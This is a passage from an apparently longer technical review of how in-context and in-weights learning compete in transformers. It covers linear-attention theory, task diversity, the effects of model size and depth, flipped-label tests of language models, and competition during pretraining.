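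The low-degree explanation also may not extend beyond regression. In Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, the degree-three function sums the context labels, each weighted by its item's similarity to the query. The matching item contributes 1, but 99 random items in 63 dimensions add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.25, so the sign of the total would be right only about 79% of the time. Near-perfect copying requires weighting the matching item more heavily relative to the others, which takes higher-degree terms. Generalization in that task is therefore not just the low-degree part of memorization.

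### Linear attention: exact results on task diversity

Linear attention is even simpler, because it can learn only the degree-three part. It leaves out the softmax, the step in ordinary attention that turns similarity scores into weights by exponentiating and normalizing them. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, reduce a single layer of this kind to

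$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Gamma \begin{bmatrix} \frac{d}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i \\[2pt] \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i^2 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\Gamma$ is a matrix of trainable weights. The prediction is linear in $\Gamma$, so training with a squared error and a weight penalty is itself a ridge regression, whose solution has an explicit formula. This makes exact results possible.

It also limits what the model can represent. Every term in the formula multiplies three numbers from the context, so no choice of $\Gamma$ can reproduce the exponential weights in the memorizing predictor. As Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention therefore can't show transience.

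Lu and colleagues calculate the errors in the limit where the dimension $d$ becomes very large. The context length and the number of tasks grow in proportion to $d$, and the number of training sequences $n$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, like the number of weights. They measure the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks, which is zero for ridge regression. When contexts are long and training sequences plentiful, this gap approaches

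$$\begin{cases}\Big(1-\dfrac{K}{d}\Big)\Big(1+\dfrac{c\,\rho}{1+\rho}\Big) & K<d,\\[6pt] 0 & K>d,\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance and $c$ is the ratio of $n/d^2$ to $N/d$. Without noise the gap is simply $1 - K/d$, the share of directions in task space that the training tasks don't cover. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions it is 0.5, and above 100 tasks it vanishes. The memorizing predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to close the same gap.

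Lu and colleagues call this a transition from memorization to generalization and relate it to the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but the two are probably different. In 8 dimensions, the transition in linear attention would come at 8 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$. Linear attention also depends on the training tasks only through their mean and second moments, so it can't distinguish two pools that share these. It "memorizes" a small pool only in the sense that it ignores directions the pool doesn't contain. In terms of the three phases, the transition at K = d determines whether the degree-three solution works for all new tasks, while the threshold in regression transformers determines whether a later, more specialized solution replaces it.

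Transformers with softmax attention and MLPs showed a similar transition, with the gap closing somewhat below K = d for dimensions of 20, 40 and 80. Those networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of only $10d^2$ sequences, so they don't show what happens in long training on fresh data. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, though simulations agree with the formulas. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of model to study test tasks drawn from a different distribution than the training tasks.

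### A solvable path through training

The results of Lu and colleagues describe a fully trained model. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve for the whole course of training, also with a single layer of linear attention. They arrange the trainable weights in a vector $\sigma$ of length $d(d+1)$. For very small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = b - A\sigma, \qquad A = \frac{1}{K}SS^\top + \lambda I, \qquad b = \frac{1}{K}Sy.$$

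The columns of $S$ contain the three-number products from each training sequence, $y$ contains the correct answers, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Along each eigenvector of $A$, with eigenvalue $\Lambda_i$, a network that starts from zero weights learns according to

$$\sigma_i(t) = \frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}\big(1-e^{-\Lambda_i t}\big).$$

As in kernel regression, the network learns components with large eigenvalues first. At $t = 3$, it has learned 95% of a component with eigenvalue 1 but only 3% of one with eigenvalue 0.01.

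Bai and Huang compared training on K = 10 and K = 100 tasks, using 10-dimensional tasks and a context length of 100. The training loss fell in both cases. With 10 tasks, it came close to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell throughout training. Simulations matched the formula for both values of K.

They also predicted the final losses from a free energy calculated for the particular training set. This is possible because, with suitable random noise in gradient descent, the weights eventually follow the Bayesian posterior.

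Neither run shows transience, since the loss on new tasks only rises with 10 tasks and only falls with 100. The role of task diversity is also uncertain, because each training sequence has its own task and K therefore counts both. Ten sequences are far too few to determine 110 weights, and a model can fit them exactly without learning regression. When the less important weights are fixed at zero and there is no weight decay, the model starts to generalize only after K exceeds $d^2$, the number of remaining weights. The theory of Lu and colleagues varies the two quantities separately, with the number of sequences scaling as $d^2$ and the number of tasks as $d$. The improvement from 10 to 100 may therefore come mainly from having more data.

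## How model size changes the balance

The transformers in this research range from about 91,000 weights in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks to 1.8 billion in the Gemini Nano fine-tuning test, and the largest language models are far bigger. Experiments seem to disagree about how model size affects the balance between ICL and IWL. Among small regression networks, the larger ones memorize more. But in a 2023 test of language models, the larger ones more often followed the context when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Some of the disagreement arises because "size" covers several properties that can have opposite effects.

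### Three meanings of size

A larger network can have more parameters for storing tasks, a wider internal state for carrying information about the context, or more layers. The stored tasks are probably mostly in the MLPs. The state is all the information about earlier tokens that the network can still use when it produces an answer. In a transformer, it consists of the keys and values that each layer computes for each token. Attention compares the query with the keys and copies from the values.

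In a standard transformer with $L$ layers, an embedding width of $d$ and MLPs four times as wide, the layers contain about $12Ld^2$ weights. After $N$ tokens, the state contains about $2LdN$ numbers. With 12 layers, a width of 64 and 17 tokens, as in the original transience experiment, the layers contain roughly 590,000 weights and the state roughly 26,000 numbers.

Doubling the embedding width quadruples the weights and doubles the state, while doubling the depth doubles both. Widening only the MLPs adds only weights, while lengthening the context adds only state. An experiment that compares small and large models changes all of these together.

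### What the theories predict

Most of the theories describe a network of fixed size, so the predictions in this table are mainly inferences from their equations.

| Account | More weights for storing tasks | More channels or state |
|---|---|---|
| Error comparison | recall becomes accurate sooner, so ICL fades earlier | ICL lasts longer if matching becomes more accurate |
| Race between learning speeds | memorization is faster, so ICL needs a larger pool | no clear prediction |
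| Shared parts (coopetition) | the in-weights part may grow faster | less conflict over the first layer, so both strategies can survive |
| Free energy | the network can approximate the memorizing predictor better, but its complexity may also change | no clear prediction |
| Rational inference | a weaker preference for simplicity, so an earlier switch to memorizing | no clear prediction |
| Kernel regression | more features allow higher-degree terms, and so memorization | no clear prediction |

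None of these theories includes a term for depth. An induction head needs two attention layers when items and labels occupy separate tokens, but the theories don't predict the effect of adding ten more layers.

Faster memorization favours IWL by preventing ICL from forming. Suppose a larger MLP memorizes every pool in half the time, while the attention head learns no faster. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the task-diversity threshold then rises by a factor of $2^{1/0.7}$, or about 2.7. Pools between the old and new thresholds now lead to IWL instead of ICL. If storage limits memorization instead of speed, more weights should also raise the threshold, especially if they enlarge the decoder that Gibson and colleagues identified as the bottleneck.

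A weaker preference for simplicity favours in-weights learning by ending ICL sooner. In the earlier compression example, lowering the rational-inference formula's complexity exponent $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 shrinks the complexity gap from 137 to 40. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the switching time grows with the square of this gap, so the network switches to memorizing more than 11 times earlier.

### Wider MLPs and wider embeddings

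Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the MLPs and found that wider ones memorized more. The boundary between generalizing and memorizing moved to larger pools. The formula matched this shift with a $\beta$ that fell exponentially with width. They suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less.

The weaker penalty is an interpretation of the measured shift in behaviour. Because $\beta$ is fitted to that same behaviour, it could also absorb other effects of width, such as faster learning. The exponential trend also can't easily continue to very large models. At $\beta = 0$ the complexity gap vanishes, and the formula no longer explains why a network would generalize first.

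In regression experiments, Panwar, Carroll and their colleagues also found that larger networks memorized more. But Raventós and colleagues found that extra width raised the threshold only in their small model, so the effect may level off.

Widening the embedding had the opposite effect in Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, where it made ICL last longer. They attribute this to less competition for the channels between layers. Memorization speed can't easily explain the result, because width also improved IWL, which by that explanation should have weakened ICL. The result is compatible with the MLP result because widening an MLP adds none of these shared channels.

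Better matching could still have helped prolong ICL. Wider networks trained only on ICL were not consistently more accurate, but according to the error-comparison theory, even an improvement too small to affect accuracy could have had this effect.

Depth made no consistent difference in the same study. The height and timing of the ICL peak showed no clear trend with depth, and ICL declined at a similar rate at each depth. The 18-layer network had a lower peak than the 12-layer one. Each setting had only two random seeds, so the study could have missed a modest effect of depth.

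### State size and the ability to learn from context

Reducing interference helps only if the network has enough state to learn from the context. Kirsch and colleagues studied this with their transformed-digit tasks. When they trained MLPs on single images with no context, the number of tasks the networks could fit grew in proportion to their size, as one would expect if they stored each task in their weights. Transformers that received a sequence of labelled examples could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including new ones, once both the network and the task pool were large enough.

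They then compared several architectures while varying the settings that most affect state size. State size was a better predictor of in-context learning than parameter count. Architectures with similar state sizes learned about equally well from context, even when their parameter counts were very different.

A standard recurrent network illustrates the problem because it must compress all its examples into one fixed-length vector, whereas a transformer's state grows with every example. After 99 examples of a new digit task, the transformer classified the next image correctly 74% of the time, compared with 25% for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. On images of clothing, which neither had seen in training, the figures were 62% and 28%.

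This doesn't conflict with the finding that width gave no consistent benefit to ICL-only networks on Omniglot. The Omniglot context held only eight drawings of two characters, so even a narrow network may have had enough state, whereas the digit task had ten classes and up to 99 examples.

Kirsch and colleagues' experiments show what a network needs to acquire general ICL, but not whether the network retains that ability. A larger size can therefore help ICL at first by providing enough state and harm it later by making memorization easier.

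### Growing and reusing layers

Two unusual ways of building a deep network help separate the effects of depth from those of parameter count. A looped model applies the same layers several times, which adds depth and state without adding weights. A grown model starts shallow and gains depth during training by duplicating some of its layers, and the copies then learn independently.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared four networks on Omniglot. Two were ordinary networks with 4 and 12 layers. A third, looped network applied 4 layers three times, and a fourth grew from 4 layers to 8 after 50,000 steps and to 12 after 100,000. As in the original transience experiment, either in-context or in-weights learning could solve the task. They trained each network with four random seeds.

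In-context learning (ICL) rose early and then gradually declined as in-weights learning (IWL) improved. The grown and looped networks kept more ICL than the ordinary 12-layer network but had weaker IWL. The grown network scored about the same as the 4-layer network on both tests. The looped network had similar ICL to those two but much weaker IWL.

The looped network's result fits the idea that storage favours IWL, since the network had only a third as many layer weights as the ordinary 12-layer network. The grown network's result is harder to explain this way, because after 100,000 steps it had as many independent layers as the ordinary network but still behaved like the shallow network it grew from. The history of the weights must therefore matter as well as their number.

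A possible explanation comes from a second experiment, in which the labels changed in every sequence so that only ICL could work. The 4-layer, grown and looped networks learned ICL earlier than the ordinary 12-layer network, though all four reached nearly 100% accuracy within a million steps. Starting with few layers may let the context circuit form before recall is well developed. Kapl and colleagues suggest that copying or repeating this early circuit then makes it harder to displace, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

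One experiment compared three language models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The ordinary model had 36 layers and 3 billion parameters, the grown model grew to that size during training, and the looped model had the same depth but only about 2.45 billion parameters. The grown and looped models predicted the first tokens of a document less accurately than the ordinary model, but improved more as the context got longer. The grown model overtook the ordinary model at around the thousandth token, while the looped model remained behind.

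Greater improvement with context therefore partly reflects weaker predictions without it. More direct evidence that these models relied on their context circuits came from disabling the heads that behaved most like induction heads, which harmed later predictions more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, the twelve strongest of these heads descended from four heads in the original four layers, ten of them from just two. Each model had a single training run, and the experiment didn't test whether ICL would fade with longer training.

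### Larger language models and flipped labels

Most evidence on the effect of size in language models comes from tests of models that are already trained. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels, such as positive film reviews marked as negative. They scored the models' answers on new examples against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples scores below 50%.

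With 16 examples per class, small models changed their answers little and rarely fell below chance. Larger models mostly followed the flipped labels. For instance, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. If it had followed the flipped labels as reliably as the correct ones, it would have scored 9.7%.

Factors other than size also mattered. No model in the original GPT-3 family scored clearly below chance, although the largest probably had 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion, scored as low as 31%, but versions trained further on instructions never fell below chance. This extra training made the models rely more on the usual meanings of the labels, but it also made them better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar".

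Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theory of why larger models are more sensitive to their context. One of their two settings is linear regression with a single layer of linear attention, where the size of the model is the rank $r$ of the matrix that compares the query with the examples. The rank is the number of independent directions that the comparison can use. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, the best model of rank $r$ gives each direction the weight

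$$v_i = \begin{cases}\dfrac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i + \sum_j \lambda_j} & i \le r,\\[6pt] 0 & i > r,\end{cases}$$

with the directions in order of decreasing variance. A small model thus uses only the most important directions, while a large one also uses the weaker ones.

Suppose one direction has variance 1 and nine others have variance 0.01 each. A rank-1 model misses only 0.09 of the total signal variance of 1.09. A full-rank model trained on long contexts can recover that 0.09, but each extra direction also adds error from label noise. With 16 examples at test time and a noise variance of 1, the nine extra directions add about 9/16 ≈ 0.56 to the squared error, much more than the 0.09 recovered. The larger model is therefore better when labels are clean and contexts are long, but worse when labels are noisy.

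The regression model explains sensitivity to random errors better than it explains the ability to follow flipped labels. Its prediction is proportional to the labels in the context, so reversing every label exactly reverses the prediction, whatever the rank. A small model would therefore follow completely flipped labels as well as a large one. Every training sequence also has a new hidden vector, so the weights store no task that could compete with the context, and the theory doesn't cover transience.

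More recent tests also weaken the simple link between model size and following flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Given eight flipped examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct followed the flipped label on about 52% of film reviews, which is close to chance. The paper's headline result, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

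*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the context. Attention-based models gained the most from additional examples. Whether a model follows flipped labels probably depends on the task, the number of examples and its training as well as its size. Comparable tests of the strongest current models are hard to find.

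### Why the results don't simply conflict

A flipped-label test measures, at one point in training, whether a model follows the context or a stored association when the two conflict. Transience is a change in what the network can do with new items as training continues. A model with strong in-context learning can fail a flipped-label test because its stored association is stronger. A large model that passes the test might have done better on it earlier in training.

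Singh and colleagues had measured both in small networks in 2023. In a version of their Omniglot task with fixed image features, networks trained on 1,600 classes never followed flipped labels more than half the time. Networks trained on 12,800 classes did, but they began to lose this ability before their accuracy on new characters with arbitrary labels had visibly declined. More diverse data thus produced the behaviour that Wei and colleagues found in larger models, without a larger network.

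Developers tend to train larger models on more text, so data diversity often grows with model size. More diverse text should favour ICL in most of the accounts, which could offset the greater ability of larger networks to memorize. But this can't explain the results for PaLM, whose three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data. The cause there must be something about the larger networks themselves, and their width, depth and state of training could all have contributed. The largest model was also trained on about 1/68 as much text per parameter as the smallest, so it may have been at an earlier stage of any slow shift towards IWL.

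### Competition during language-model pretraining

Testing for transience in a language model requires copies saved throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) come closest to such a test in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They tested 17 evenly spaced copies of each of several models, including six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets.

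One study distinguished recognizing a familiar task from learning a new one. To measure recognition, it gave the examples random labels, so a model could succeed only by identifying the task and using prior knowledge. To measure learning, it replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols. Recognition resembles the memorizing predictor in regression, and learning from symbols is closer to the generalizing one.

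Wang and colleagues counted the two abilities as competing when one rose and the other fell between successive training checkpoints, each by more than one percentage point. Every model they examined showed some competition, and some showed it more than half the time. In the larger Pythia models, competition began earlier but was weaker on average, with one exception. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models learn both abilities sooner and have more room to keep them separate, much as Singh and colleagues suggest for wider embeddings.

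The evidence for a real conflict is limited, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The negative correlation between the strength of competition and a model's final in-context learning performance (−0.59) is suggestive, but it comes from a small number of models that differed in many ways.

The effect of the data is closer to what the formal accounts predict, which is that more data should delay memorization and repetition should encourage it. Among models of similar size, competition came later in those with larger training sets, perhaps because there was more to memorize. In CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, competition increased again in the last stage of training, which reused text from an earlier stage. Neither comparison isolates the effect of data size or repetition.

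Recognition and learning from arbitrary symbols usually peaked at different points in pretraining, so at least one was below its best at the end. That could be transience or just a fluctuation. Transience would appear as a lasting decline in learning from arbitrary symbols while recognition and the training loss kept improving, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a decline.

A single ICL score may also be too coarse to detect such a decline. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) distinguishes between copying an answer from the prompt and composing one from several pieces of information. Across models and series of checkpoints, the underlying abilities developed on different schedules. An average score could therefore hide a decline in one form of ICL while another was still improving.

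No study appears to have tested any of the formal accounts on transience during language-model pretraining. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the many rare words in natural language may delay the loss of ICL until after ordinary training runs end, and that developers who train small models on unusually large amounts of text could eventually encounter it. It is also unclear how to apply the formulas to ordinary text, because they require a known pool of K tasks and the losses of an ideal memorizing and an ideal generalizing predictor, none of which are available for such text.
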